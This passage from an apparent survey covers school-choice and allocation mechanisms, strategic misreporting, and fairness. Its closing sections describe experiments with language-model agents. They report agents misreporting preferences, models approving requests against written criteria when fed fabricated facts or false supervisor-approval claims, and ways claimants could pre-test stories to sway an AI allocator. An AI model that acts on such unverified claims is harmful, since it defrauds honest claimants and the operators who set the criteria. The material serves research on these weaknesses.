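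If everyone is sophisticated, no one has an advantage, but the rule may still do badly. In *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism*, Ortega (2025) considers equal numbers of pupils and one-seat schools, with random preferences and priorities. If all pupils are honest, about 63% get their true first choice. In every equilibrium among sophisticated pupils who know each other's preferences, that share falls towards zero as the market grows. With 1,000 pupils, the average pupil gets their 7th choice if all are honest and their 145th in the worst equilibrium. The best equilibrium is the deferred-acceptance outcome, which is not much worse than honesty by average rank.

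The school office might not notice any of this. Pupils can reach any of these equilibria by each ranking first the school where they will end up, and the records then show that every pupil got their first choice. Similarly, in the two-slot example, the recorded total rose while the true total fell.

When pupils report honestly, deferred acceptance places them at slightly less preferred schools on average than the Boston rule does. Ortega (2026), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance*, proves that under honest reports the average rank of a pupil's school grows at the same rate under both rules, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pupils. In simulations with 10,000 pupils, the average rank was 8.44 under the Boston rule and 9.74 under deferred acceptance.

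### When a lottery breaks the ties

Pathak and Sönmez assume that every school ranks all pupils strictly. Real priorities are usually coarser. For example, a school may put siblings first and draw lots among everyone else. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) study the extreme case in which all pupils have equal priority at every school, and find that both of Pathak and Sönmez's comparisons can reverse.

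Suppose two schools have one seat each, and three pupils all value the better school at 3, the other at 2 and no place at 0. If all three are sophisticated and use the same strategy, each puts the better school first 80% of the time and gets 1.67 on average. Suppose instead that one of them, Dan, is sincere, and the others know it. His honesty commits him to putting the better school first, which makes it less attractive to the others, so they put it first only 60% of the time. Dan's average benefit rises to 1.8 and theirs falls to 1.6.

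Sophisticated pupils can also prefer deferred acceptance. Suppose four pupils compete for one seat at each of two schools, and all of them value the first school at 4. Two are sincere and want only that school. The other two are sophisticated and value the second school at 3. Under the Boston rule, the sophisticated pupils do best to rank the second school first, and each gets it half the time, for an average benefit of 1.5. Under deferred acceptance, they can try for the first school without reducing their chance of getting the second. Each gets the first school a quarter of the time and the second half the time, for an average benefit of 2.5. The sincere pupils get 2 on average under the Boston rule and only 1 under deferred acceptance.

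Both reversals depend on the lottery. With strict priorities and full information, sophisticated pupils know which school will take them, so they lose nothing by having only one useful application. A rival with higher priority at the better school would also ignore Dan's commitment, since Dan couldn't take the seat from them. With a lottery, the first application may fail. Dan's presence then lowers everyone's odds, and pupils who lose a fallback option are worse off.

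Babaioff and colleagues prove that in large random markets with such lotteries, a constant fraction of sincere pupils and of sophisticated pupils are better off under the Boston rule, and another constant fraction of each group are better off under deferred acceptance. The proof guarantees a fraction of only a little over one pupil in 10,000, though the true figure may be much higher. Estimates from real school systems also differ on who gains.

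Dan's advantage also depends on the others knowing that he is sincere. Babaioff and colleagues point out that avoiding a crowded school is easy, while a reputation for never backing down is hard to get. They conclude that policymakers who care mostly about fairness should usually still choose deferred acceptance, while those who care mostly about efficiency should probably choose the Boston rule, which takes some account of how strongly people want a school. Dishonest users can also commit to a strategy. A company that publicly sets its software to request the best slot every time could deter rivals in the same way, and may convince them more easily than a single family could.

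### Cheaper lies

Users can gain an advantage by knowing the rule or by inflating their claims at lower cost. In the earlier pass-mark example, a place was worth 1, inflation cost 0.1 a point, and a pass mark of 70 filled the places with everyone whose merit was 60 or more. Suppose merit is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and half the applicants, group A, can inflate for 0.05 a point because they can afford good advisers. The other half, group B, still pay 0.1.

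Members of A will now add up to 20 points to win a place, and members of B up to 10. A pass mark of 70 would admit everyone in A with a merit above 50, and too many people overall. A pass mark of 75 exactly fills the places. It admits members of A with a merit of at least 55 and members of B with at least 65, so A gets 45 of every 80 places although the two groups are equally deserving.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves a general version of this result. Its decision-maker has no fixed number of places and publishes one rule to accept qualified applicants and reject the rest. Even if the decision-maker knows exactly how hard it is for each group to inflate its scores, every rule worth considering can err only by accepting unqualified members of the group that can inflate more easily or rejecting qualified members of the other group.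 In the example, separate marks of 80 for A and 70 for B would avoid both errors. But decision-makers often can't lawfully set different standards for different groups, and if they could, members of A would have a reason to pass themselves off as members of B.

An obvious remedy is to help group B with its costs, for instance by paying for advisers. Hu and colleagues show that this can leave both groups worse off. In their example, scores run from 0 to 1, and an applicant is qualified with a true score of at least 0.4 in group A or 0.3 in group B. (The lower bar for B reflects disadvantages that depress its scores.) Raising a score from $x$ to $y$ costs $c(y)-c(x)$, with

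$$c_A(x)=8\sqrt{x}+x,\qquad c_B(x)=12\sqrt{x}.$$

Without a subsidy, the decision-maker's best cutoff is 0.398. This admits every qualified member of B and no unqualified ones, but it also admits unqualified members of A with true scores as low as 0.272. If the decision-maker can also subsidise B, the best plan is to pay 44% of B's costs and raise the cutoff to 0.546. The decisions about A are then all correct, but qualified members of B with true scores between 0.300 and 0.348 lose their places. Members of B who still get in pay more, even after the subsidy. For one with a true score of 0.36, the cost of reaching the cutoff rises from 0.37 to 0.93 of the value of a place.

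Members of A get no subsidy and face the higher cutoff too, so no applicant in either group gains, some in both lose, and only the decision-maker benefits. The subsidy brings the two groups' costs closer together, which makes a strict cutoff less damaging to B, so the decision-maker raises the cutoff for everyone. The harm comes from the new cutoff, since under the old one the subsidy would have cut the costs of B's qualified members, though it would also have let in some unqualified ones. Hu and colleagues prove only that such cases exist, and give two more examples, so the result is a reason for caution about subsidies but doesn't show what most of them would do.

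### What strictness costs honest applicants

Even without a subsidy, a decision-maker who expects inflation will raise the bar. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what this does to people who deserve to pass. They define the *social burden* as the average cost to a qualified applicant of reaching the cutoff, including applicants for whom the cost would be too high to be worth paying. In the example with groups A and B, where everyone with a merit of 60 or more is qualified, the burden grows as follows:

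| Pass mark | A gets in from | B gets in from | Burden on A | Burden on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 50 | 60 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 75 | 55 | 65 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 80 | 60 | 70 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Milli and colleagues prove that the gap between the groups widens with each step whenever one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's and qualified members of both groups start from the same scores. They also prove that any cutoff more accurate than one that ignores inflation puts a larger burden on qualified applicants.

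The gap in burden between groups can widen even if inflating a score is equally hard for everyone. Milli and colleagues looked at 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If each extra point is equally hard for everyone to gain, every increase in the cutoff then adds more to the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers than on creditworthy white ones.

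Milli and colleagues give the example of aid organisations, which increasingly use machine learning to decide where help should go after a disaster. The people who need aid may find it very hard to change how they appear in the data, so a cutoff strict enough to stop all gaming would hurt them most. But an organisation that ignores gaming will waste scarce supplies. Milli and colleagues recommend a cutoff between the one that stops all gaming and the one that ignores it.

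The usual tests for fairness can miss the problem. In the example, the two groups have identical merits, so a pass mark of 75 selects equal shares of both when tested on true merits. But once people respond to the pass mark, each point still costs members of B twice as much. Keswani and Celis (2022) prove in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* that rules with equal selection rates can still impose higher costs on a disadvantaged group. They propose limiting the cost gap itself when training the rule, which lowered costs for minority groups in tests on credit and income data.

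### Hard computation as a defence

In the two-slot example, the best lie was obvious. When it isn't, a user has to search for it, and *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) suggested that the difficulty of this search could protect a rule. The paper describes a voting rule whose winner is easy to compute but for which finding a successful lie is *NP-complete*, even for a voter who knows everybody else's preferences. Every known method for solving NP-complete problems can take time that grows explosively with the size of the problem. The paper also shows that many standard voting rules lack this protection.

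The idea started a large literature, but the protection is weak for two reasons. First, it needs many options. As *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* points out, finding a beneficial false ballot can't be computationally hard for a single voter when the number of options is fixed, because the voter can try every possible ballot, of which there are only six with three options.

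Second, NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a rule can be NP-complete to manipulate even if almost all real elections are easy to manipulate. Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, tested how hard manipulation is by experiment. He looked for *phase transitions*, the narrow regions where instances switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable, which is where the hard cases of other NP-hard problems are found. His results increased his doubt that complexity was any sort of barrier. He found the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidate each round and transfers their ballots, easy to manipulate in practice, although it is one of the few rules that are NP-complete to manipulate even for one voter. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) reviews this work along with theorems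 showing that manipulation is easy in typical cases, and concludes that the barrier is ineffective in many settings.

*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) defends the approach by arguing that worst-case hardness is a necessary first step, because there is no point in asking how often a problem is hard if it's always easy. It adds that showing a shortcut often works doesn't prove that the average case is easy. Both points are correct, but they justify the research more than they show that hardness protects against manipulation. The paper also mentions a common justification for the approach, that manipulators would be software agents with neither human intuition nor the computing power for NP-hard problems. This poorly describes the software a well-funded claimant can use now.

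Any remaining protection fails first against the user with the most computing power. A ranking of ten options can take 3.6 million forms. If simulating the rule once takes a hundredth of a second, one computer needs about ten hours to try them all, and a thousand computers need 36 seconds. With twelve options, one computer needs 55 days and a thousand need 80 minutes. If the allocator decided every week, only the user with a thousand computers could finish that search in time. Better search methods shorten both times, but the ratio between them stays the same unless the richer user also has a better method.

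Some rules are therefore hard enough to manipulate that only well-equipped users can find a profitable lie. These rules work like the pass mark of 75, because they make lying easy for one group and hard for another. Simpler rules let everyone lie profitably, and a rule protects others from the largest user only if even that user can't find a profitable lie.

Giving everyone the same computing power would remove this unfairness but not the damage. The survey *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) opens with a fictional election in which so many voters manipulate that the least popular option wins. To see how this can happen, suppose seven voters each give 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second. Three rank the options L, B, U, three rank them B, L, U, and one ranks them U, L, B. With honest votes, L gets 10 points, B gets 9 and U gets 2. If the first six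 voters all rank their favourite's main rival last, L gets 7, B gets 6 and U gets 8, so U wins although six of the seven voters like it least.

### What a strategy-proof rule leaves in place

Under deferred acceptance, parents can't do better than ranking schools truthfully, so inside knowledge of which schools are popular and extra computing power don't help them choose a ranking. Experiments show that some people still misreport. The guarantee also covers only the ranking of schools. The rule takes each pupil's priority as given, and priorities depend on facts such as home address, which families can change or falsify.

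Suppose Cara has top priority at Lake because she lives nearby, but Ben's parents give a false address even closer to the school. Everyone ranks the schools honestly. Lake tentatively accepts Ben and rejects Anna, who then applies to Hill and displaces Cara. Cara applies to Lake, which now rejects her, and she ends up at Mill. The Boston rule produced the same outcome when Anna and Ben were sophisticated and Cara was sincere.

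Ben's parents could also buy a house next to Lake, which would produce the same assignment without any false report. An address check would stop a family that faked its address but not one that bought a house, so the allocator needs verification to counter fabricated evidence and a different priority rule to counter the advantage of wealth.

Both cases are realistic. *Multi-District School Choice* (Gonczarowski, Yin and Zhang, 2024) cites a 2005 report estimating that between 7.8% and 12% of high-school pupils in Berkeley, California, lived outside the district and attended unofficially. It also cites an estimate that parents pay 2.1% more for a house if test scores at the local school are 5% higher.

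In Gonczarowski and colleagues' model, two districts each run their own assignment, and only some pupils can choose where to apply. Some sophisticated pupils prefer their own district to use deferred acceptance, whichever rule the other district uses, and some gain when a sincere pupil becomes sophisticated. Pathak and Sönmez proved the opposite of both results for a single district. Gonczarowski and colleagues don't conclude that districts should return to the Boston rule, and they say that sophisticated pupils who prefer deferred acceptance might be rare. But a district that considers only its own pupils can wrongly predict who will gain from a new rule, because families who can afford to move, or are willing to lie about where they live, will change districts in response.

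## Experiments with people and AI agents as claimants

Deferred acceptance removes the reward for a false ranking, but pupils still have to realise that honesty is best. The models of unequal users also assume that sophisticated users find their best lie whenever a rule rewards lying. Economists have tested both assumptions in laboratories for about twenty years, and researchers have begun to run the same tests on AI agents.

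### People under rules that reward honesty

In *School choice*, Chen and Sönmez (2006) paid groups of 36 people according to which of seven imaginary schools they got into. Participants knew what each school was worth to them but not to others. Each submitted one ranking, under the Boston rule, deferred acceptance or *top trading cycles*.

In top trading cycles, each school points to the pupil with the highest priority there, and each pupil points to their favourite school. When these links form a loop, every pupil in it gets the school they point to, and the process repeats for the remaining pupils. With Anna, Ben and Cara, Lake points to Cara, who wants Hill, and Hill points to Ben, who wants Lake. Ben and Cara therefore swap priorities and both get their first choice, while Anna gets Mill. Under the Boston rule Anna could avoid Mill by ranking Hill first, but here Ben and Cara would still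 swap, because top trading cycles is strategy-proof and she cannot gain by misreporting.

Most participants misreported under the Boston rule, and this lowered the group's total payoff. Under deferred acceptance, about 72% were honest, so more than a quarter misreported even though they had nothing to gain. Later experiments found less honesty. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) cites a review that reports honesty rates of 30% to 70% under deferred acceptance.

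Knowing about rivals seems to make people more likely to lie, even when lying can't help them. Pais and Pintér (2006), in *School Choice and Information*, varied how much participants knew about one another and found that they were much more likely to be honest when they knew little. Chen, Liang and Sönmez (2016), in *School choice under complete information*, gave participants complete information and found that they ranked more honestly under top trading cycles than under either of the other two rules.

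In 2017, Shengwu Li proposed an explanation for why people fail to see that honesty is their best strategy under a strategy-proof rule. Suppose three people pick, in random order, from slots worth 10, 6 and 0 to each of them. If they pick in turn, each can see that they should take the best remaining slot. If they instead submit rankings in advance and a computer picks for them, an honest ranking could leave someone with 0, while ranking the second slot first could bring 6. To see that honesty is best, a person has to compare the two rankings separately for each possible order. Li calls a rule *obviously strategy-proof* if people can skip this step because even the worst outcome of continuing honestly is at least as good as the best outcome of departing from honesty. In his laboratory, about 36% of games with submitted rankings ended differently than they would have under honest play, compared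 with about 7% when people picked in turn. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski later proved that deferred acceptance is not obviously strategy-proof in general.

Laboratory stakes are small, but people also make these mistakes when their careers depend on the ranking. Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek gave a paid ranking exercise to 1,714 American medical students in the days after they submitted rankings to the national match for hospital training posts. The match uses a form of deferred acceptance, and in the exercise, which had a similar rule, 23% misreported. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied the real rankings in Israel's match for graduate psychology programmes. Some programmes offered the same place with and without a scholarship, and about a fifth of the applicants who ranked such a programme either put the unfunded place higher or left the funded one out. Weaker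 applicants did this more often. The mistake costs money only if the applicant would have won the scholarship, so many who made it probably lost nothing.

Some misreports under deferred acceptance are not mistakes. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) points out that honesty is guaranteed to be a best strategy only if pupils can freely rank every school. If each pupil may list only one school, for instance, Anna gets no seat by honestly listing Lake but wins one by listing Hill, much as under the Boston rule. In experiments with short lists, more people misreport, mostly by adding a school that is sure to take them. An operator who limits requests to save work can therefore turn a strategy-proof rule into one that rewards inside knowledge.

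### People under rules that reward lying

People are no better at lying when lying would benefit them. *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting* (Featherstone and Niederle, 2016) uses a game simple enough to solve by hand. Five pupils each value a seat at Gold at 100, at Silver at 67 and at Bronze at 25. Gold has two seats, and the other two schools have one each. Three pupils are "Top" and two are "Average". Every school takes Top pupils first and draws lots within each group.

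Under deferred acceptance, the Top pupils fill Gold and Silver and get 89 on average. The two Average pupils have an even chance of Bronze, worth 12.5 on average. Under the Boston rule, an Average pupil should rank Silver first. If both do so, each gets it half the time and averages 33.5. Top pupils should still rank Gold first but put Bronze second, because Silver will already be full, and they average 75. An Average pupil who honestly ranks Gold first gets nothing.

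Participants in the experiment avoided honest rankings under the Boston rule, but they rarely found this equilibrium. Even after playing repeatedly and seeing the results, they were generally far from their best reply. Featherstone and Niederle also cite an experiment by Daniel Fragiadakis and Peter Troyan in which the only equilibrium required misreporting, and participants played it about 1% of the time. The theory of the Boston rule therefore exaggerates how well ordinary people exploit it without help from a parents' group like Boston's.

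In a second version of the game, pupils' preferences varied at random, and each pupil knew only the probabilities of the others' preferences. Under the Boston rule, honesty was then best on average, though not in every case. Participants were honest about as often as under deferred acceptance, where honesty is always best, and the Boston rule gave them better places. This suggests that for people, the weaker Bayesian condition, that honesty is best on average, can elicit honesty about as well as strategy-proofness. But the designer has to know how preferences are distributed.

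### AI agents in matching markets

AI agents that act for claimants could change both results, by following a truthful rule more reliably and by finding lies that people miss. Hoshino and colleagues tested this in small markets where five agents, each running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, applied for five places. They described the same market as hiring, high-school admission or nursery places, used five sets of preferences, and ran each combination 100 times. Every agent knew the rule and everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find.

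One of the rules was *efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance*, which corrects an inefficiency in ordinary deferred acceptance. In the example, Ben holds the seat at Lake long enough to push Anna out, then loses it to Cara. The adjusted rule removes Lake from Ben's list and runs again. Anna and Cara then get their first choices, Lake and Hill, and Ben still gets Mill. The rule is not strategy-proof, but someone who doesn't know the others' preferences can never be certain afterwards that they would have done better by lying. Claudia Cerrone, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Onur Kesten found that people reported their preferences more honestly under this rule than under ordinary deferred acceptance.

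Hoshino and colleagues copied the instructions for these two rules from that experiment, so the first two rows of the table compare people and agents on closely matched tasks. The human figures in the other rows come from experiments with different instructions.

| Rule | Strategy-proof? | Honest rankings, people | Honest rankings, AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | about 55% | 95% |
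| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | about 70% | 87% |
| Choosing in random order, from submitted rankings | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | 87–96% in Pais and Pintér's experiment | mostly 70–90% with Gemini |

Under deferred acceptance, the agents were far more honest than people. Unlike people, they were also more honest under that rule than under the adjusted rule. They often misreported under the Boston rule, and in the cases that Hoshino and colleagues examined, the agents that did so usually got a better place than if everyone had been honest. Featherstone and Niederle's participants lacked this skill, although the agents had the advantage of knowing everyone's preferences. Under the adjusted rule, many of the agents' lies backfired.

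Top trading cycles is the exception. Although it is strategy-proof, Gemini agents were less honest under it than under the adjusted rule, which isn't strategy-proof. GPT agents usually showed the reverse. Misreports also made allocations less efficient. In the hiring version, some sets of preferences led to an efficient allocation in fewer than half the runs, while honest rankings would have produced one every time. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents either failed to follow the rule's steps or reasoned their way into strategizing when it couldn't help them, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

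Some agents named the rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt contained neither. They may have been honest under deferred acceptance because their training data included textbooks about it. An operator who invents a new strategy-proof rule can't count on agents being honest under it. Hoshino and colleagues recommend publishing explanations of a rule's properties, so that future models learn them.

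Agents' honesty also varied with the wording. Averaged over all the rules, they were honest 58% of the time when the market was about jobs and 62% when it was about schools or nurseries, although the problem was mathematically the same.

These tests understate what a determined user could do. Each agent submitted a single ranking and could not learn from earlier rounds. GPT-5.2 ran with extended reasoning off, nothing real was at stake, and nobody told the agents to look for weaknesses in the rule or gave them software to simulate it. Under the Boston rule or the adjusted one, a user with all these advantages could probably do better than these agents. The experiment also gave every applicant in a market the same model. If only some families had such agents, the others would be like Pathak and Sönmez's sincere pupils under the Boston rule, while under a strategy-proof rule they could lose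 only through their own mistakes.

### When one side has the better agent

The evidence on unequal agents comes mostly from bargaining, which bears only indirectly on allocation based on reported preferences. When a buyer and seller haggle, no rule makes honesty the best strategy, so a more skilled agent can always gain an advantage, whereas under a strategy-proof allocator it gains nothing by misreporting its ranking. The bargaining evidence is more relevant to allocators that negotiate or weigh arguments.

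Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over real products such as cars, electronics and houses. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. When the DeepSeek-R1 model played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1% off the listed price. Replacing the buyer's agent with one of three weaker models raised the average payment by 1.1% to 2.1%. Replacing the seller's agent instead cut the seller's revenue by 6.9% to 14.1%. In separate tests of models from one family that differed only in size, larger models got better deals as both buyer and seller.

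The buyer's loss is smaller partly because a buyer who gives up and pays the listed price loses only the discount a better agent would have won, while a weak seller can be pushed down to cost or below. The weakest models sometimes lost more. GPT-3.5 and the smallest Qwen model accepted prices above their budget in more than 10% of cases. Others told the seller their budget when asked, then paid more than the listed price because the seller raised its price to match.

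In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded the employees' own goods for them for a week without supervision. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting the large model, Claude Opus 4.5, or the small one, Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. One broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

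The people with the weaker agent hardly noticed their disadvantage, rating their deals about as fair as the others did (4.06 against 4.05, where 4 is neutral). Of the 28 people who had each model in one of the mixed runs, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. If this carries over to allocation, complaints would be a poor way to detect that users with weaker agents are losing out. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction. But Anthropic carried out only the deals from a run in which everyone had Opus, so the price gap comes from trades that never took place. The participants were also all volunteers at one company.

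Two other studies seem to contradict the idea that a better model gets a better deal. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in negotiating the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000, while two of the models settled at $225,000, which gives the buyer the entire $10,000 gain. Shah and colleagues conclude that bargaining ability does not improve with better models.

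Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models, in which a buyer who privately knows how much it can resell agrees a quantity and a payment with a supplier. When OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.2 played both sides, the buyer got 37.9% of the joint profit. When the smaller GPT-5-mini played both sides, the buyer got 41.9%. It looks as if the stronger buyer gave more away, but the seller was stronger too. Liang and Xu therefore also paired the two models with each other:

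| Buyer's share of the joint profit | Seller is GPT-5-mini | Seller is GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer is GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Buyer is GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

The stronger buyer does better than the weaker one against either seller, and the same is true of sellers against either buyer. The house sale has the same problem. Each of the four models negotiated only with itself, so we can't tell from the prices which model would beat another. All four models were also small.

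Capability predicts bargaining results less reliably when the models come from different companies. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3% of the profit when selling to the flagships of OpenAI and Google, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9% as a seller and took 66.7% as a buyer. Qwen3-Max tended to start from its costs and concede, while Gemini opened by claiming more than 80% of the profit. Zhu and colleagues compared several generations of models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, so differences in ability outweighed differences in style. Style matters more among flagships of similar strength. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the companies' rankings will change as new versions appear.

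Capability mattered more for avoiding contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest tier of models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them. The middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the flagship models never did.

Each side's claimed patience had the largest influence on how the profit was split. Both agents knew the rate at which each side's profit shrank with every round of delay, and these rates accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that the design could explain, compared with 8% for the model's tier. A firm that delegates bargaining can state any rate in the prompt, so it can misreport its patience. Liang and Xu calculated what a firm would earn by doing so. When a seller's profit really shrank by 30% a round, seven of the nine models earned more for the seller if the prompt stated 10%. When the true rate was 10%, no model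 gained on average from a false rate as a seller, but five of the nine did as buyers, by claiming to be less patient than they were.

This lie requires only knowing which false figure works with which model, not money or computing power, but a firm that can run thousands of test negotiations is best placed to find that out. The gains are probably overstated, because Liang and Xu picked the best rate using the same data they used to measure the gain. The other side also took each stated rate at face value and never gave a false one itself.

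## Tests of language models as allocators

When a language model is the allocator rather than the claimant, researchers have to infer from its choices what it favours and whether a claimant can change its decision with a false statement.

### What models favour when nobody lies

In Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, a model hands out work. The recipients are 12 smaller language models of very unequal ability, and each task counts as a job opportunity for whoever gets it. Each of the 63 simulated cases contains 50 questions on which the same recipients tend to do well, so giving them all the work raises output and lowers equality. The score is

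$$(1-\text{Gini})\times\text{return on cost}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone gets the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when one recipient gets them all. The return is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. Shi and colleagues tested 20 models and four simple rules:

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return on cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
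| Rule: one of the recipients with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| Best model, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Worst model, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: one of the top six by returns so far | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

Two of the simple rules beat every model, and random choice beat 15 of the 20. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put output ahead of equality. All 20 spread the work less evenly than random choice, but none achieved more than 57% of the return of the rule that pursued only returns. Much of the inequality therefore produced no extra return.

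Part of the reason is that the allocator starts with a public rating of each recipient's general ability. Models that rank high on chatbot leaderboards tended to keep following these ratings even when the recipients' actual results did not match them. The ratings in this test were genuine, but if recipients could write their own, they could probably get more from such an allocator by exaggerating their ability.

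Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models ten division problems that economists had earlier put to people, and asked for the fairest division 100 times each. The recipients are hypothetical and have no preferences of their own. In one problem, three people value three goods at (45, 30, 25), (35, 40, 25) and (50, 5, 45), and there are also 5 units of money. If the first person gets the first good, the second person the second and the third person the third, their benefits are 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to the second person makes all three equal. Of the human participants, 55.1% proposed this division. GPT-4o proposed it 8% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never.

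When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of divisions instead, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems. Claude usually picked it too, while Gemini and Llama almost never did. The models' answers also changed with the order in which the prompt listed the goods or the people. An operator who rewords the question may therefore change the welfare function.

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge a division from a recipient's point of view. They reused an experiment in which 150 people imagined being one of four pirates with a share of a treasure and decided whether that share was acceptable or whether to swap. Models gave the same answer as the matched person between 55% and 67% of the time. The newest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, agreed 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4. Agreement was highest for very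 small and very large shares, where people also agreed with one another. Models were stricter than people about shares that met only the weaker standards of fairness. People also sometimes accepted a swap that left them worse off but helped someone else, which models almost never did.

These tests measure fairness in different ways. In *Don't Try This at Home*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah compare models with Spliddit's Nash-product algorithm. They gave the models everyone's values as numbers, for random problems and for 4,835 real ones from Spliddit. They measured the sum of benefits, the Nash product, and how close each division came to being *envy-free up to one good*, which means that nobody would prefer another person's share after some single good was removed from it.

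The algorithm beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all three measures, and the models got worse as the problems grew. Claude came closest to the algorithm and achieved a higher sum than a rule under which people take turns picking. Telling a model to maximise the sum or the Nash product, instead of asking for a "fair" division, changed the results only slightly, so stating a welfare function in the prompt did not make the models maximise it. The models date from 2024, and the prompt told them to answer without showing any reasoning. Newer ones may do much better, but no model can get a higher Nash product than an algorithm that maximises it.

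Real cases rarely come as numbers. *Street-Level AI* used real records of homeless households and found that models predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than the official vulnerability scores did, although those scores were not good predictors either. A follow-up, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), had three models compare people two at a time, for both homelessness services and emergency care, and combined the answers into rankings. A model's comparisons can contradict each other, putting A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, and its rankings can change from run to run. Llama had the fewest contradictions, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. A low rate of contradictions doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, because a model that ranked people in a new random order each run would never contradict itself within a run. Unstable rankings also favour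 anyone who can apply repeatedly, since each application is another chance to be ranked highly.

### Wording that moves the decision

Shi and colleagues also changed the allocator's instructions. When they limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening ten of the models with penalties for inequality, or promising them rewards for equal treatment, raised equality by 0.08 on average and reduced the return on cost. The pressure in these tests came from the operator's instructions. Claimants in the benchmark wrote nothing, and Hosseini and Khanna left strategic behaviour out of their study.

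Claimants' words matter in *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), a benchmark of 600 written requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real crowdfunding appeals. Fourteen models divided $10,000 among small groups of these requests. Lukk kept the need the same and changed only its cause. In different versions of one rent request, the writer lost a job after months of weak sales, quit to look for something better, or was fired for missing shifts because of drinking.

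Requests with an outside cause received $469 more on average than requests that followed from the writer's own choice, which in turn received $691 more than requests with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Requests received another $795 when the writer added that they had begun to put things right, for instance by entering treatment. An equal split among five requests would be $2,000 each.

The name on a request mattered much less. When requests also differed in their circumstances, the average gap was $121 between racial groups and $102 between men and women. When they differed only by name, most models split the money equally. Lukk suggests that the models may have detected the test, or that the pattern resembled bias tests in their training data.

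Lukk's study is about bias, so none of its requests is true or false. But nothing in the format stops a person who quit from claiming to have been laid off, or a person who still drinks from claiming thirty days of sobriety. These lies are free to tell. Anyone who can run the same model can also test several stories beforehand and send the one that gets the most money. Because the total is fixed, this leaves less for honest people with unattractive stories.

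### Claimants who make things up

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, tested outright fabrication. A model reviewed refund requests, insurance claims and similar requests. It received written criteria, a fact sheet from the company's verified records, and a customer's note that the prompt labelled as unverified. In 130 requests, exactly one required item, such as a receipt, was missing, and the fact sheet recorded its absence. The criteria therefore clearly required denial, and any approval that relied on the customer's note was a mistake.

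Emotional appeals, arguments from the verified facts, and insults combined with threats raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points over a neutral note. With reasoning switched off, a made-up fact that filled the gap raised wrong approvals by 5.7 to 22.1 points in all four model families. A false claim that a supervisor had already approved the request usually failed, but Seed-2.0-Mini with reasoning on accepted it in 42.1% of cases.

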